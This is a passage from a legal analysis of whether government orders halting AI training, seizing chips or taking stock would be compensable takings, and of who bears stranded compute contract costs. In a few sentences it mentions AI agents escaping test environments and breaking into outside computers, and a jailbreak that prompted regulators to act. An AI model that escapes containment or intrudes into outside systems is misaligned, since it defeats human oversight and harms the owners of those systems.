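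The government could also order the developer to delete its own weights. Maryland did something like this when it banned devices that make guns fire faster. In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), a federal appeals court found no per se taking, because owners did not have to give the devices to the state or anyone else, and because it read the *Lucas* rule as limited to land. One judge dissented on the takings claim. A developer could answer that deletion leaves it with nothing, but whether that is enough to make it a taking when the property is movable is one of the less settled questions. The government would also defend deletion as preventing harm, a defence that applies to training bans too.

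A seal that only shows whether someone has used a chip enforces a ban on use, so the gold mine case would probably govern. If officials lock the racks and keep the keys, they control the chips even though the chips never leave the building. The developer would then have a good argument for a per se taking, and it would also lose the income from its existing models.

**Inspectors in a data centre.** The majority in *Cedar Point* said that health and safety inspections will generally not be takings, because the government may require access in return for a benefit such as a licence, if the condition is related and roughly proportionate to the risk. It gave inspections of pesticides and nuclear materials as examples. An inspector who is in a data centre all day is more intrusive than a union organiser who comes for three hours, as in *Cedar Point*, but owners of US nuclear plants have to provide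 rent-free office space for resident inspectors.

A halt order alone gives companies nothing in return for letting inspectors in, so the government would be on safer legal ground with a law that licenses some training on condition of inspection. Even that might not be enough, because in *Horne* the Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special benefit and contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides. Much would depend on which of the two judges thought advanced AI more closely resembled. In a rented data centre, the cloud provider would normally bring the claim, since it owns the building that the inspectors enter.

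A small government-owned monitoring device fixed permanently to each chip resembles the cable boxes in *Loretto*, and its size would not be a defence. The owner would probably receive little compensation, however, and regulators can avoid most of the problem by requiring the owner to buy and install the device. The Court said in *Loretto* that its ruling did not affect rules requiring landlords to provide smoke detectors. Monitoring software is further from a physical occupation, though a developer could still object if the software sent trade secrets to the government.

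### Taking company stock

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the federal government take half the stock of the largest AI companies, arguing that AI was built from humanity's collective knowledge. He calls this a one-time 50% tax. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* argues that stock is private property and that taking half of it is confiscation, whatever it is called. The article accepts that taxes and takings can be hard to tell apart, but argues that the distinction is clear here because one of Sanders's main aims is government control of the companies.

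In the worked example, half the stock is worth $50 billion, while a general order costs $30 billion. A claim over the stock would be stronger than one over a halt order even if the stock were worth much less, because the government would own shares that it could vote and collect dividends on, whereas a halt order gives it nothing to own.

A harder case would be an order that lifts the halt for any company that hands over shares. The government would call this a condition of a benefit, like a safety inspection. It would then have to explain how owning shares makes a training run less dangerous, and might say it needs votes on the board. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, stakes acquired through regulatory pressure or subsidies, like those the Trump administration has taken in Intel and other companies, are also open to legal challenge but less obviously unconstitutional than outright confiscation.

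## When a training ban costs so much that the government must pay

A general order lets the developer keep its chips and earn something from them, so its takings claim would almost certainly depend on the Penn Central test. The test comes from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), a dispute over Grand Central Terminal. New York had made the station a protected landmark and would not let the railway company that owned it build an office tower of more than fifty storeys on top. The company argued the city had taken the space above the station. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. The company could still run the station at a profit and transfer some of its unused building rights to other land nearby.

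The majority said it had no set formula. It looked at how much the rule cost the owner, how much it upset "distinct investment-backed expectations" (roughly, what an investor could reasonably count on when it spent the money), and the character of the government's act. The Court has never said how much weight to give each factor. In *Lucas* it accepted that an owner who loses 95% of a property's value may get nothing under this test.

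### Choosing what to measure the loss against

Economic impact is the value lost as a fraction of the property's total value, and the two sides would argue mostly about which property to count. The loss looks total if a court counts only the asset that the order hits, but it may look small if the court counts everything the developer owns.

The main guide is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017). Four siblings owned two adjoining lots on the St. Croix River, one of which had a family cabin. They wanted to sell the empty lot to pay for moving the cabin. State and county rules protecting the river treated small adjoining lots with the same owner as a single lot, so the family could not sell the empty one separately. Measured on the empty lot alone, the loss was severe. The lot was worth perhaps $40,000 if nobody could build on it, while the government's appraisal implied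 a value of almost $400,000 if somebody could. But the same appraisal valued the two lots together at $698,300 under the rules and $771,000 without them, a drop of about 9%.

The Court voted five to three to count both lots as one property and found no taking. Justice Kennedy wrote that judges should ask what a reasonable owner would expect to count as one property. They should consider how the law divides the land, its physical features, and whether the restricted part adds value to the rest, as an empty lot can by giving a cabin privacy.

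A judge would have to adapt these points, which are about land, to chips and weights. In the worked example, the choice looks like this:

| What the court counts | Value before the order | Loss | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unfinished run | $2 billion, at cost | $2 billion, if it cannot resume | 100% |
| The chips the developer owns | $10 billion | $3 billion | 30% |
| The whole company | $100 billion | $30 billion | 30% |

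The developer would want the court to treat the training run alone as the property at issue. Somebody could buy the saved weights separately, like an empty lot. But the developer made them with its own chips and data, for its own products, which is a reason to count them together with its other assets. The government would also object that the developer is defining its property as whatever the order stops. The Supreme Court rejected that approach for the air space in *Penn Central* and for the 32 months of the Lake Tahoe building ban. The $2 billion is also only what the developer spent, and a half-trained model may be worth much more or much less.

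The chips and the company both lose 30%, but this is a coincidence of the invented figures. A court that counted the chips and the training run together would find a loss of $5 billion out of $12 billion, or 42%.

Counting the whole company could be unfair too. If the same developer were a division of a technology group worth $3 trillion, the $30 billion loss would be only 1% of the group's value, and an independent rival would have a far better claim for the same loss. The U.S. Supreme Court said that there may be reason not to count all of an owner's holdings if they lack a special relationship to one another, so a judge might well leave out the group's phone and advertising businesses.

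### How large the loss has to be

The developer's best precedent is about apartment buildings. Starting in the 1960s, the federal government encouraged companies to build low-income housing by insuring cheap forty-year mortgages. It controlled the rents until the owner paid off the mortgage, which the owner could do after twenty years. As the twenty years ran out, Congress worried about losing the cheap housing, and in 1988 and 1990 it passed statutes that stopped many owners from paying off their mortgages early.

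In *Cienega Gardens v. United States* (2003), the Federal Circuit held that this was a temporary taking from four of the owners, even though they had kept their buildings and tenants and Congress had in 1996 restored the right to pay early. Their return was about 96% lower than they could have earned by investing elsewhere. The court also objected that Congress had made a few owners pay for housing that taxpayers could have funded.

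The decision is weaker than it looks, because the government had not challenged the owners' figures. When eight other owners won about $44 million in the trial court, the government did challenge the method, and six of seven judges voted to throw out the awards in the Federal Circuit's *Cienega Gardens v. United States* (2007). The trial judge had compared each year's income with what the owner could have earned that year. The majority said that he should have compared the loss with the value of the whole property, and suggested two ways to do so:

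- Compare the property's market price with and without the restriction on the day it began.
- Compare the income lost to the restriction with all the income that the property would have earned over its useful life, adjusting both for the fact that later money is worth less.

In the Federal Circuit's *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011), the outcome depended on how the court measured the loss. The same statutes had restricted the owner of a New Orleans complex for five years. The owner's return fell by 81% over those years, but the loss was only 18% when measured against the whole property, and the owner got nothing. The judges knew of no case in which a court had found a taking when value fell by less than half, although a 77% fall had been enough.

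The judges plainly disliked the rule they were applying. They wrote that extending it to other temporary restrictions would "virtually eliminate all regulatory takings", and they described it as limited to disputes over the two housing statutes. The developer could therefore ask a court to look at the twelve months of the halt rather than the life of the chips.

Suppose a chip lasts five years, earns the same amount each year, and makes half its income from training. A one-year halt costs the owner half of that year's income but only a tenth of the chip's lifetime income. The 30% fall in resale value in the example is larger, perhaps because buyers fear that the government will renew the order or because every seller is looking for buyers at once.

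Of these figures, only the one for the run is above 50%, so the example developer would probably lose on economic impact unless it persuaded the court to treat the run as separate property. Its chances would improve if the government renewed the order until the company had lost most of its value.

### Should the developer have expected a halt?

The government could quote the developers' own statements to argue that any company that made them and then spent $10 billion on chips can hardly claim it never considered government intervention. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license the most capable models. Later that month, he and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

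Courts also expect owners of movable goods to accept a lot of new regulation. In *Holliday Amusement v. South Carolina* (2007), a federal appeals court denied compensation to a supplier of video poker machines, which had been legal in the state for decades before legislators banned them. The judges said owners of such goods must anticipate rules that hurt their business, particularly in a field as controversial as gambling.

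The developer would answer that it expected some regulation, but not a ban. Asking for a licensing agency is different from asking for a ban, and a company that warns about danger might reasonably expect safety tests. No federal law had required a licence to train a model. A 2023 executive order made developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In *Cienega Gardens*, the government similarly argued that the owners knew they were entering a sensitive and heavily regulated field. The judges replied in 2003 that knowing this did not make every change foreseeable, and that the owners could not reasonably have expected to lose the right to pay early. Tobacco companies are also used to regulation, yet *Philip Morris* found that they could expect their ingredients to stay secret.

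Another practical objection to using the warnings is that lawyers will tell companies not to talk about risk if doing so loses them their right to compensation.

The test is objective, so what Altman privately believed matters less than what a reasonable investor in the industry would have assumed. Investor documents can be good evidence of that. In *CCA Associates*, the owner said it had invested mainly for the right to leave the housing programme after twenty years. But prospectuses for similar projects mostly promoted the tax benefits, and most valued the proceeds of leaving at one dollar. The Federal Circuit decided that the owner's expectation was not reasonable for the industry. A developer that has told investors the government might stop its training would have a similar problem, while one that presented the next model in its prospectus as the main reason to invest would have helpful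 evidence.

Much would depend on when the developer spent the money. A developer that bought chips in 2021 had much less reason to expect a training ban than one that bought them after the Commerce Department's letter in June 2026, or after November's lawsuit for a freeze on more capable models. Even a late buyer would not automatically lose, because the Court repeated in *Murr* that buying after a restriction takes effect does not by itself defeat a takings claim. This factor probably favours the government for recent investments and is close to even for older ones.

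### An order for everyone or for one company

The majority in *Penn Central* was more willing to find a taking when the government physically invades property than when a public programme adjusts "the benefits and burdens of economic life". A general order to stop training is a good example of such an adjustment, because each developer that has to stop also benefits from its rivals stopping. Its current model stays competitive for longer, and it can spend less on the next one.

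In *CCA Associates*, the majority required the government to prove benefits of this kind, while Judge Dyk thought the owner had to prove its net loss. This disagreement doesn't affect the worked example, because investors had already taken these benefits into account when they valued the company at $70 billion. Subtracting them again would understate the loss.

An order that names one company gives that company no such benefit, and its rivals gain from its absence. The developer's fairness argument is strongest against this kind of order. The Supreme Court has often said that the Takings Clause exists to stop the government from making a few people carry a burden that the whole public should carry. In his *Penn Central* dissent, part of which Princeton University reprints, Justice Rehnquist asked whether all of New York's taxpayers should pay to preserve landmarks or only the buildings' owners.

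But he was in the minority, and a rule may hit one owner hard for a good reason. If only the named developer's agents have broken out of their test environment, the government can say it is regulating a danger that only one company happens to pose. If a rival has had the same kind of incidents and may keep training, that explanation fails, and a court may be more willing to make the government pay the developer.

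### Bricks, beer and cedar trees

The government's oldest defence is that it owes no compensation for banning a harmful use of property. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), Peter Mugler had built a brewery when beer was legal. Kansas then banned alcohol, and a building worth $10,000 as a brewery was worth $2,500 at most for anything else. The Supreme Court said forbidding a harmful use was not a taking. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), Los Angeles had grown up around a brickyard and then banned brickmaking in the area. The owner received no compensation, although he said the ban had cut his land's value from $800,000 to about $60,000, a loss of more than 92%.

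*Miller v. Schoene* (1928) is a more awkward case, because the owners had done nothing most people would call wrong. A fungus that lives on red cedars was killing Virginia's apple crop, so the state ordered people to cut down their ornamental cedars. It paid for the felling but not for the lost trees. The Court unanimously held that the state could choose to save the more valuable kind of property.

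A developer would probably cite *Lucas* in reply, where Justice Scalia wrote that the difference between preventing harm and conferring a benefit is often "in the eye of the beholder". A halt could be seen as protection from a dangerous technology or as a way to give the public time to prepare at the developer's expense. Scalia's exception to the total-loss rule covers uses that "background principles" of property and nuisance law already barred. His example was a nuclear plant that turns out to stand on an earthquake fault. The government can make the owner close it without paying compensation, even if the plant was the only economic use of the land.

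Training a large model has not been a nuisance so far. Under *Lucas*, long use by similar owners is a sign that the law allows that use, but "changed circumstances or new knowledge" can alter this. Evidence that a certain kind of training produces models nobody can control might count as new knowledge. The government doesn't need to show that training is a nuisance to defend a general order, though, because the example developer keeps most of its value and the *Lucas* rule for total losses does not apply. The government would instead cite the danger under the third *Penn Central* factor, where the Federal Circuit has said that judges consider how strong the government's interest is.

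The government sometimes has to pay even when it acts to prevent harm. In *Yancey v. United States* (1990), the Federal Circuit held that a 77% loss was large enough for a taking and made the government pay a Virginia family of turkey breeders. Federal officials had imposed a quarantine to stop a deadly bird flu. The Yanceys' flock was healthy, but they could no longer sell its eggs for hatching and had to sell the birds for slaughter. *Yancey* may be more useful to a developer than the housing cases, because the property was movable, there was no war, and nobody doubted that the government was fighting a real disease. A developer with a good safety record could argue that, like the Yanceys, it had to stop because of a danger that arose elsewhere, though it would still need a loss much larger than 30%.

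The emergency defence is narrower. It succeeded in *Caltex*, over the Manila oil terminals, and it also covers officials who pull down houses to stop a fire. If officials learned that a training run was about to produce a model that could escape, the government might not have to pay for stopping that run. A twelve-month order covering every developer is much harder to see as a response to an imminent danger.

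### A danger that may never occur

These older cases involved hazards that people had seen, such as drunkenness, smoke and dying apple trees. Nobody has seen an AI system cause a catastrophe on the scale some developers warn about, and experts disagree about how likely one is and how it would happen. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside computers, did real harm, but a developer could argue that better security would deal with them and that they don't justify stopping all large training runs.

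Courts have not required certainty that harm will occur. An earthquake may never hit the nuclear plant in Scalia's example. In *Rose Acre Farms v. United States* (2009), the Federal Circuit refused to compensate an egg producer that could not sell fresh eggs from farms linked to salmonella outbreaks, although only a small share of the eggs was likely to be infected. But these examples are only loosely comparable to AI training, because geologists can estimate how often a fault slips and inspectors can test hens, while the risks of AI are much harder to measure.

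The closest case to a training ban is a dispute over a nuclear plant. Allied-General Nuclear Services had spent more than $200 million on a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, that would reprocess spent reactor fuel to recover usable material, and the government had encouraged the project. In 1977, President Carter decided to stop commercial reprocessing because it separates plutonium, which can be used in bombs, and because he hoped other countries would stop too. The plant never opened. The company sued for $500 million, according to the trial court's opinion in *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*.

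It lost, and the Federal Circuit said in 1988 that nobody has a protected right to use property in a way that endangers public safety. The feared harm was remote, because it depended on what foreign governments would do with plutonium years later, and the plant itself might have run safely. That is fairly similar to stopping a training run because of what a later model might do, or because a pause at home might help bring about a pause abroad.

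A company that had relied on the plant also lost, in the Federal Circuit's *NL Industries, Inc. v. United States* (1988). It had built a costly fleet of special equipment to carry spent fuel to Barnwell, and the change of policy made the equipment useless.

The developer can point out that nuclear companies needed federal licences from the start and knew they might not get them. Even so, the decision is a serious obstacle for anyone seeking compensation for a stranded investment, because the loss was very large and the government had helped cause it.

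A developer seeking compensation should also be careful about arguing that AI is not dangerous. In *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005), the Supreme Court held that whether a rule works is not a separate test for a taking. The argument that the halt is pointless belongs in a due process claim, and a court that accepted it would strike down the order rather than require the government to pay compensation.

### Thomas Merrill's reading of "taken for public use"

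Merrill (2025), a law professor at Columbia, reads the words "for public use" in the Takings Clause as defining when the government must pay. Most lawyers read them as a ban on taking property for a private purpose. In *The Meaning of “Taken for Public Use”*, Merrill argues that the Constitution requires compensation when the government forces somebody to hand over a particular asset, such as land for a road, as a "building block" in a public project, but not when the government acts for some other reason.

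Merrill starts from the fact that the government often takes property without paying for it, through taxes, fines, seizures of rotten food and other means. The Supreme Court treats these as a list of exceptions, which it adds to as needed, and has never given one principle that explains them all. Merrill says that his reading explains nearly all of them, since officials who seize rotten food, for example, don't want to use it.

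The wording helps him, because the clause requires payment for property taken for public use but doesn't say that the government may take property only for public use. History gives him some support too. There is almost no record of what the people who adopted the clause in 1791 thought it meant, but colonies increasingly paid for land for roads and public buildings, and a writer in 1803 guessed that the clause was meant to stop the army from seizing supplies.

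Two wartime cases show the difference he has in mind. In *United States v. Russell* (1871), the government had to pay for steamboats it took to carry goods for the Union army. In *Caltex*, it did not have to pay for the oil terminals it destroyed to keep them from Japan.

On this reading, the government would almost never have to pay for a halt order, because it wants the chips to stop training and has no project of its own to use them for. The result would change if it used the idle chips for a public research laboratory.

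One objection is that the government can ruin an owner just as badly by destroying property as by using it. In *Pumpelly v. Green Bay Company* (1871), a dam authorised by a state flooded a man's land, and the Supreme Court said it would be absurd to deny him payment because nobody had used the land. Merrill replies that the project did use the land, because the water held back by the dam had to go somewhere. He keeps regulatory takings to stop governments from using regulation to get property for a project without buying it.

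*Cienega Gardens* arguably fits Merrill's view, because Congress wanted the apartments themselves to keep housing poor tenants. *Yancey* does not, because the quarantine served only to stop a disease. Courts have not adopted Merrill's reading, and several Supreme Court decisions since *Lucas* have gone against it. For now, the government could use it as an extra argument but not rely on it.

Merrill also offers a test for borderline cases. Judges could ask whether a restriction is closely connected to the harm and roughly proportionate to it, as they already do when a city demands land in return for a building permit. A restriction that fails would be a taking. With AI, judges would have to guess whether a halt is proportionate. If a halt lowers the chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe by one in a thousand, it is worth $50 billion on average. If it lowers the chance by one in 100,000, it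 is worth $500 million. Five companies like the one in the example would lose $150 billion between them, and nobody can show which of the two probabilities is closer to the truth.

### COVID-19 closures

The largest recent set of takings claims over orders to stop work came from the pandemic, and businesses lost nearly all of them. In an early case, *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (2020), Pennsylvania's highest court upheld the governor's closure of businesses he did not consider essential. It relied on the Lake Tahoe case because the closure was temporary. In *Golden Glow Tanning Salon v. City of Columbus* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled against a Mississippi salon that had to close for about seven weeks. In *Blackburn v. Dare County* (2023), another federal appeals court ruled against owners of holiday homes on the North Carolina coast, after the county kept non-residents out for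 45 days.

These decisions help the government, because the salon lost all its income during the closure, while the example developer would keep much of its own. But the salon's closure lasted seven weeks, and the AI halt would last a year. The judges also knew that people were dying and that the closures responded to an emergency. A government defending an AI halt would need to explain why courts should be as lenient when the danger has not yet arrived.

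Landlords had more success challenging a federal pandemic ban on evicting tenants who had not paid rent. In *Darby Development v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit let them sue, treating the ban as a physical taking because they had to let people stay in their buildings. A developer that has to leave its chips idle is in the salon's position, because it does not have to let anyone else use its property.

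### National security and the TikTok law

Owners have done at least as badly when the government acts for national security. In *Chang v. United States* (1988), American petroleum engineers lost well-paid work in Libya because of President Reagan's sanctions. The Federal Circuit denied them compensation because relations with Libya were already bad when they signed their contracts, and anyone who does business abroad knows that Congress controls foreign trade. The owners of gold mines that the government closed during the Second World War also got no compensation.

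The TikTok law of April 2024 is the closest of these to AI. It gave TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, a choice between selling the app and losing access to American app stores and hosting services. TikTok argued, among other things, that this was a taking because it would leave the American business with no economic use. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument in December 2024 because ByteDance could still sell the business and so had not lost everything. The Supreme Court upheld the law the next month but considered only the free speech challenge.

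TikTok had based its claim on the rule for total losses, so the ruling does not show whether it would have won under the Penn Central test. TikTok might have had a strong argument on economic impact if the court had counted only the American business. Its argument about investment expectations was weaker, because governments have banned imports for centuries and two presidents had already tried to deal with the app before Congress acted.

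A US developer training models in Texas could fairly argue that neither case covers it, because it has no foreign owner and isn't importing anything. It would also have no buyer for the unfinished training run, since a general order would bar anyone else from completing it. But it could still sell its existing models, whereas TikTok faced the loss of its entire American service.

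## Who bears the loss on compute contracts

Under a general order, the example developer could not train on its rented chips but would still owe $5 billion a year for them. Real commitments are far larger. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed plans to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing power, equipment leases and data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss as $895 billion computing commitments raise IPO*. About $70 billion of that is due within twelve months, and the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

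How much compute spending a halt would strand depends on the terms of each contract. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be* describes the main ones, based on a confidential prospectus that Anthropic wrote before the public filing.

| Supplier | Commitment in September | Can Anthropic get out? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom-related equipment leases | $161.2 billion | Largely not, except after a default |
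| Google | At least $111.1 billion | No: it pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | $110 billion | No, on similar terms |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Largely yes, on 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft breaches the contract and does not fix it |

The contracts that Anthropic cannot easily leave make up about 80% of the $518 billion total. That share may not hold for the $895 billion, because the published totals combine different kinds of commitment, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045 as Electricity Costs*. Anthropic would also use some of the capacity to serve customers, which a training halt would still allow.

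### The steel that Omnia never received

A contract can be property under the Takings Clause, so a developer might ask the government to cover the rent on compute it can no longer use. The main obstacle is the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923).

In May 1917 a group of investors sold assets worth about $3.7 million to the Allegheny Steel Company. They took $500,000 in cash and the rest as a discount on 58,000 tons of steel plate to be delivered in 1918, according to the argument printed with *Omnia Co. v. United States* in U.S. Reports. Omnia, a company they set up, took over rights under the deal. Before Allegheny delivered any plate, the government requisitioned the company's entire 1918 production for the war and told it not to fill Omnia's contract.

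Omnia lost at the U.S. Supreme Court. Justice Sutherland agreed that the contract was property, but held that the government had taken only the steel, which made the contract impossible to perform. "Frustration and appropriation are essentially different things," he wrote. He also worried that under the opposite rule the government would owe money on an "appalling number" of contracts, because it had taken over railways, shipyards, telephone lines and the output of many factories during the war.

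The example developer has a weaker takings claim than Omnia had. Omnia got no steel, and the government itself used the steel. Under a general order, the cloud provider can still supply every chip, and the developer can still use them to run its existing models.

A year later, the Court reached the opposite result in a case about a shipbuilding contract, *Brooks-Scanlon v. United States* (1924). The government had requisitioned a ship that a builder was making for a private buyer. It took the buyer's place in the contract, received the ship early and benefited from a price well below the wartime market, according to Justia's summary. The Court held that the government had taken the buyer's contract and owed its value at the time. A developer could use this decision if officials took over its compute contract and ran government work on the chips at the price the developer had negotiated.

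### How later courts have applied Omnia

The Federal Circuit has relied on *Omnia* several times when a new law or policy ruined a business. In *Chang*, sanctions stopped American engineers from performing their contracts in Libya, but the government didn't take over the contracts.

*Huntleigh USA v. United States* (2008) extended this to a case where the government took over the work itself. Huntleigh screened airport passengers for airlines. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress gave the job to a new federal agency, so the airlines no longer needed Huntleigh. The court held that the agency had not taken Huntleigh's contracts by replacing it. So a developer probably could not recover its rent just because the government had stopped private training and started a training programme of its own.

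A developer would have a better takings claim if the government used the developer's rented chips than if it only halted training. In *International Paper v. United States* (1931), a paper mill had a right to draw water from a power company's canal at Niagara Falls. During the First World War, the government requisitioned all of the power company's electricity, which meant diverting the mill's water to the generators, and the mill closed for most of 1918. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the mill's right to the water. The comparison isn't exact, because the mill's right was an interest in land under New York law, whereas most compute contracts give the developer a service.

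*A&D Auto Sales v. United States* (2014) gives developers another argument. General Motors and Chrysler closed many dealerships in 2009 while receiving federal rescue money, and the dealers claimed that the government had required the closures as a condition of the money. The Federal Circuit held that *Omnia* did not defeat their claim at the outset, because they alleged that officials had intended to end their contracts, rather than ending them as a side effect. But the dealers still had to show that the government had coerced the carmakers, and that their contracts would have been worth something without the rescue. The Federal Circuit had reasoned similarly in *Cienega Gardens*, where Congress aimed its housing statutes at the owners' right to pay off their mortgages early.

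An order telling cloud providers to cancel every contract with developers above a certain size would be aimed at compute contracts in that way, whereas a ban on training is not. The government might prefer such an order because a few large providers are easier to monitor than many developers, but it would have a weaker defense in a takings case.

A company whose compute contract is cancelled because of a halt may still have no takings claim. Anthony Piszel was the chief financial officer of Freddie Mac, a mortgage company that the government took control of in 2008. Its federal regulator had him dismissed and told the company not to pay the severance it had promised. In *Piszel v. United States* (2016), the Federal Circuit found no taking because he could still sue Freddie Mac for breach of contract. By the same reasoning, a provider could still sue a tenant that stops paying, and a developer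 could still sue a provider that cuts it off. If a halt law abolished those claims, *Piszel* would be much less of an obstacle to a takings claim.

### What the developer would owe its provider

The government will therefore probably not pay for the loss, so the developer and the provider will have to divide it under their contract and state contract law. Suppose the example developer used 60% of its rented capacity, costing $3 billion a year, for training and the rest, costing $2 billion a year, to serve customers.

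Lawyers would start with the force majeure clause, which lists events that excuse a party from performing. Many of these clauses list government orders, but many also do not excuse payment. A clause that did excuse payment might save the developer up to $3 billion, since the order does not affect the rest of the capacity. If the clause does not list government orders, the developer would have to rely on general words such as "events beyond its control", which most courts read narrowly. A decision reprinted in Open Casebook's *Non Performance without Breach* limits such words to events of the same kind as those listed. A company in that case had argued that a worker's disability excused it from performing because the disability was beyond its control.

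Without a helpful clause, the developer could argue impracticability, which excuses a party whose performance has become impossible or extremely difficult because of an event that both sides had assumed would not happen. A government order can be such an event, but the developer's obligation is to pay money, which the order does not prevent. The doctrine is more useful to the provider. If officials seized the chips under a custody order, the provider would not be liable for failing to supply them, and the developer would normally not have to pay for what it did not receive.

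Frustration of purpose fits the developer's complaint better. It applies when both sides can still perform, but an unexpected event has destroyed the main reason for the contract. The standard example is *Krell v. Henry* (1903), in which a man rented rooms in London to watch a coronation procession. The king fell ill, the procession did not take place, and the court released him from the rest of the rent.

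American courts seldom go that far. *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), decided by California's highest court, is close to the developer's case. In August 1941 a dealer took a five-year lease on premises in Beverly Hills to sell new cars. The following January the federal government restricted new car sales, and the dealer moved out. Justice Traynor held the dealer to the lease because war restrictions had been foreseeable, the dealer could still sell some cars, and the landlords had offered to lower the rent and allow other uses.

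The developer has the same two problems, since it can still serve customers and may have seen a halt coming. Public warnings about AI would hurt its case here as well as its claim to compensation from the government. Traditional contract law separates mistakes about present facts from wrong predictions, as Open Casebook explains, and the belief that training would stay legal for four years was a prediction. The developer would have its best case if both sides had designed the cluster for training and it did other work badly.

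The length of the halt also matters. A temporary obstacle usually suspends a duty rather than ending it, so a one-year halt would be unlikely to cancel a four-year contract. But in 1917 Britain's House of Lords released builders from a six-year reservoir contract after a wartime ministry had ordered them to stop work and sell their equipment, because such a long interruption would have made it a different contract. Repeated renewals of a training halt could bring it closer to that case.

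A party generally can't use these excuses if it caused the problem itself. In 1935 judges in London heard an appeal from Nova Scotia about a company that had hired a trawler but received fishing licences for only three of its five boats. The company gave the licences to other boats and refused to pay for the hired one, and it lost because it had chosen which boats to leave idle. A developer with a limited computing allowance would face the same objection if it used the allowance on its own chips and stopped paying for rented ones.

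Under a named-company order, the provider could also argue that the developer's unsafe models had caused the order. But the provider could have helped cause it too. Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing and, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026), also found the suspected jailbreak that led to the June letter. A developer's lawyers might well argue that a provider forfeits its rent by warning officials, but an honest warning would probably not have that effect.

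### Promises to pay regardless of use

In most of its large contracts, Anthropic promised to pay for capacity even if it does not use it, which goes further than an ordinary lease. Courts usually enforce such promises between businesses. The provider borrowed money and built a data centre because the developer had accepted the risk of not needing it.

Some contracts excuse the buyer. In *International Minerals v. Llano* (1985), a New Mexico mining company had promised to buy a minimum amount of natural gas each year or pay for it anyway. New state pollution rules then made it impractical to run the equipment that burned the gas. A federal appeals court excused the company from paying because the contract reduced the minimum if the buyer was "unable" to take the gas for reasons beyond its control. An AI developer would need similar wording, and would have to explain why it was unable to take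 computing capacity that it could still use to serve its customers.

Equipment leases may be even stricter. In a finance lease, a company buys equipment that a customer has chosen and rents it to that customer. Under the commercial code that nearly every state has adopted, a business customer that has accepted the equipment must keep paying whatever happens. Lawyers call this the "hell or high water" rule. If the Broadcom-related leases are finance leases, Anthropic might have to keep paying for chips even after the government had seized them.

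For the example developer, the year's bill could look like this:

| Contract and order | Owed for the year |
|---|---|
| General order, payment due regardless of use | $5 billion |
| General order, clause excuses payment for capacity that the developer may not use for its intended purpose | $2 billion |
| General order, contract cancellable on 90 days' notice | About $1.2 billion |
| Custody order, ordinary service contract | Nothing while the government holds the chips |
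| Custody order, finance lease | Possibly $5 billion |

Cancelling is cheap, but the developer might then have no chips when the halt ends. It could instead keep the chips and use them to serve its existing models to more customers. If that earned an extra $1 billion, its loss on the $3 billion of training capacity would fall to $2 billion. But under a general order, every developer would try to do the same, and prices would probably fall.

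A developer may be unable to pay the full amount it owes, in which case the loss moves to suppliers and lenders. On one set of Anthropic's leases, Broadcom has agreed to cover the gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the sale price of the equipment if Anthropic defaults, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion. Suppose $10 billion is outstanding. If the equipment sells for $7 billion, Broadcom pays $250 million. If a general halt has cut the price to $4 billion, Broadcom pays $3.25 billion. The lenders lose $2.75 billion in either case.

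### Protection under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to require companies to put defence orders ahead of others and to direct how they allocate scarce materials and services. A company that obeys may break its contracts with other customers, so under 50 U.S.C. 4557 nobody is liable for "damages or penalties" that result directly or indirectly from complying with an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

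In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court threw out a jury award of more than $24 million to Eastern for late aircraft deliveries. The manufacturer said it had put military orders for the Vietnam War first. The court held that the protection could apply even where officials had asked for priority informally.

The protection covers only orders under the Defense Production Act. A halt under export control law or a new AI statute would not qualify unless Congress added a similar provision. The main sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, has its own protection for people who comply in good faith. The Defense Production Act is also an odd basis for a halt, because its main purpose is to get things made. The Pentagon considered using it against Anthropic in early 2026 to compel the company to provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's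 *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

Even if the act applied, it might not excuse the developer from paying its rent, because an order to stop training does not prevent anyone from paying the $5 billion owed under the contract. The protection would be more useful against a customer who sued because the developer had not delivered a promised new model. It also would not require the government to reimburse the developer. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), chemical companies that had settled claims over Agent Orange, a herbicide they made for the military, sought reimbursement from the government. The Supreme Court said the provision gives immunity from liability, not a right to reimbursement.

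### Contracts with the United States, and halts ordered by a state

The developer might instead have a contract with the federal government, perhaps to rent a supercomputer at a national laboratory or to train a model for a federal department. If the government halts training, the developer could sue for breach. The government would rely on the sovereign acts doctrine, under which it is not liable as a contractor for public and general acts it performs as a government.

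In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man bought silk from the Army, but another part of the government stopped railways from carrying silk as freight. The price had fallen by the time his silk arrived. He recovered no damages, because a private seller would not have been liable for the government's restriction either.

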